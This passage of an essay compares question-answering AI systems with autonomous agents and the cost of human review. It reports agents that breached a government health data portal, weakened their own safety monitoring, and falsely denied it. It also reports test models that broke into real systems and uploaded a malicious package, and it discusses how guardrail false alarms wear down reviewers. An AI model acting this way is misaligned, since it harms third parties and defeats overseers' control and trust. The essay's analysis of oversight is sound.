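OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's October article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* One of the most serious incidents was in June, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's November article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A system that could only answer questions would not have entered the portal. A person would have had to enter it on the system's advice, and could have noticed that the data belonged to a government.

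In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the company had no satisfying explanation, though it thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence. A system that could only answer questions would have had no way to change the monitoring settings. It could still have made the false denial, since that was an answer, so the system would also need to be honest.

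Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

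A question-answering design might not have prevented these break-ins. The model would have described an attack, and a tester would have decided whether to launch it. But a tester who also believed that the network was simulated might well have gone ahead. Requiring approval for each step would have helped only if the tester had noticed the signs that the models discounted. The test would also have measured how well the models could describe an attack rather than how well they could carry one out.

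Any help from a question-answering design would have come from limiting what the system could do, whether or not it had goals. An oracle that badly wanted the Medicare data still could not have entered the portal, while a scaffold built around a predictor with no goals could have.

### What it costs to allow only answers

Human approval slows some kinds of work only slightly and others a great deal. Suppose that one round of a chemistry experiment takes 24 hours, made up of nine hours of planning, three hours of human review and a 12-hour reaction. If AI makes the planning almost instant, a round takes about 15 hours. Without the review it would take about 12, so keeping the review makes each round about 25% longer.

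Now suppose the experiment is a software test that runs for one minute, and review still takes three hours. If planning is instant, a round takes three hours and one minute with review and one minute without it, so the laboratory that keeps its reviewers takes 181 times as long. This difference helps explain why agents spread so quickly in programming. It also matters for AI research, where many experiments are software.

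In other jobs, a system that only answers can't do the work at all. Chai and Railton give the example of a driverless taxi, which has to avoid an accident in a fraction of a second and can't wait for a person to consider its suggestion. They also argue that acting on an expectation is a way of testing it, so a system that never acts has to rely on tests that others have chosen to run.

A guardrail is meant to let the agent keep most of its speed, since a predictor can check an action far faster than a person can. But a person still has to review every false alarm. If the water company's agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the guardrail wrongly stops 1% of them, people have to review 100 harmless actions. At five minutes each, that is more than eight hours of work a day, and a reviewer who has seen nothing but false alarms for weeks may start approving everything. The company could raise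 the threshold to get fewer alarms, but the guardrail would then stop fewer risky actions.

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, accept that a highly capable AI could in theory be an oracle without goals. They still expect the most influential systems to be autonomous agents, because human oversight is slow and expensive and companies are under pressure to reduce it. Gwern thinks regulation and fear of rare disasters may delay the move to autonomous agents, but that the pressure will always be there.

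The pressure to use agents depends on who pays for their mistakes. If the water company must compensate everyone its agent poisons, three hours of review may be worthwhile. If other people bear most of the losses, a company that uses AI only for answers will lose business to one that also uses agents, even if both know that agents are more dangerous.
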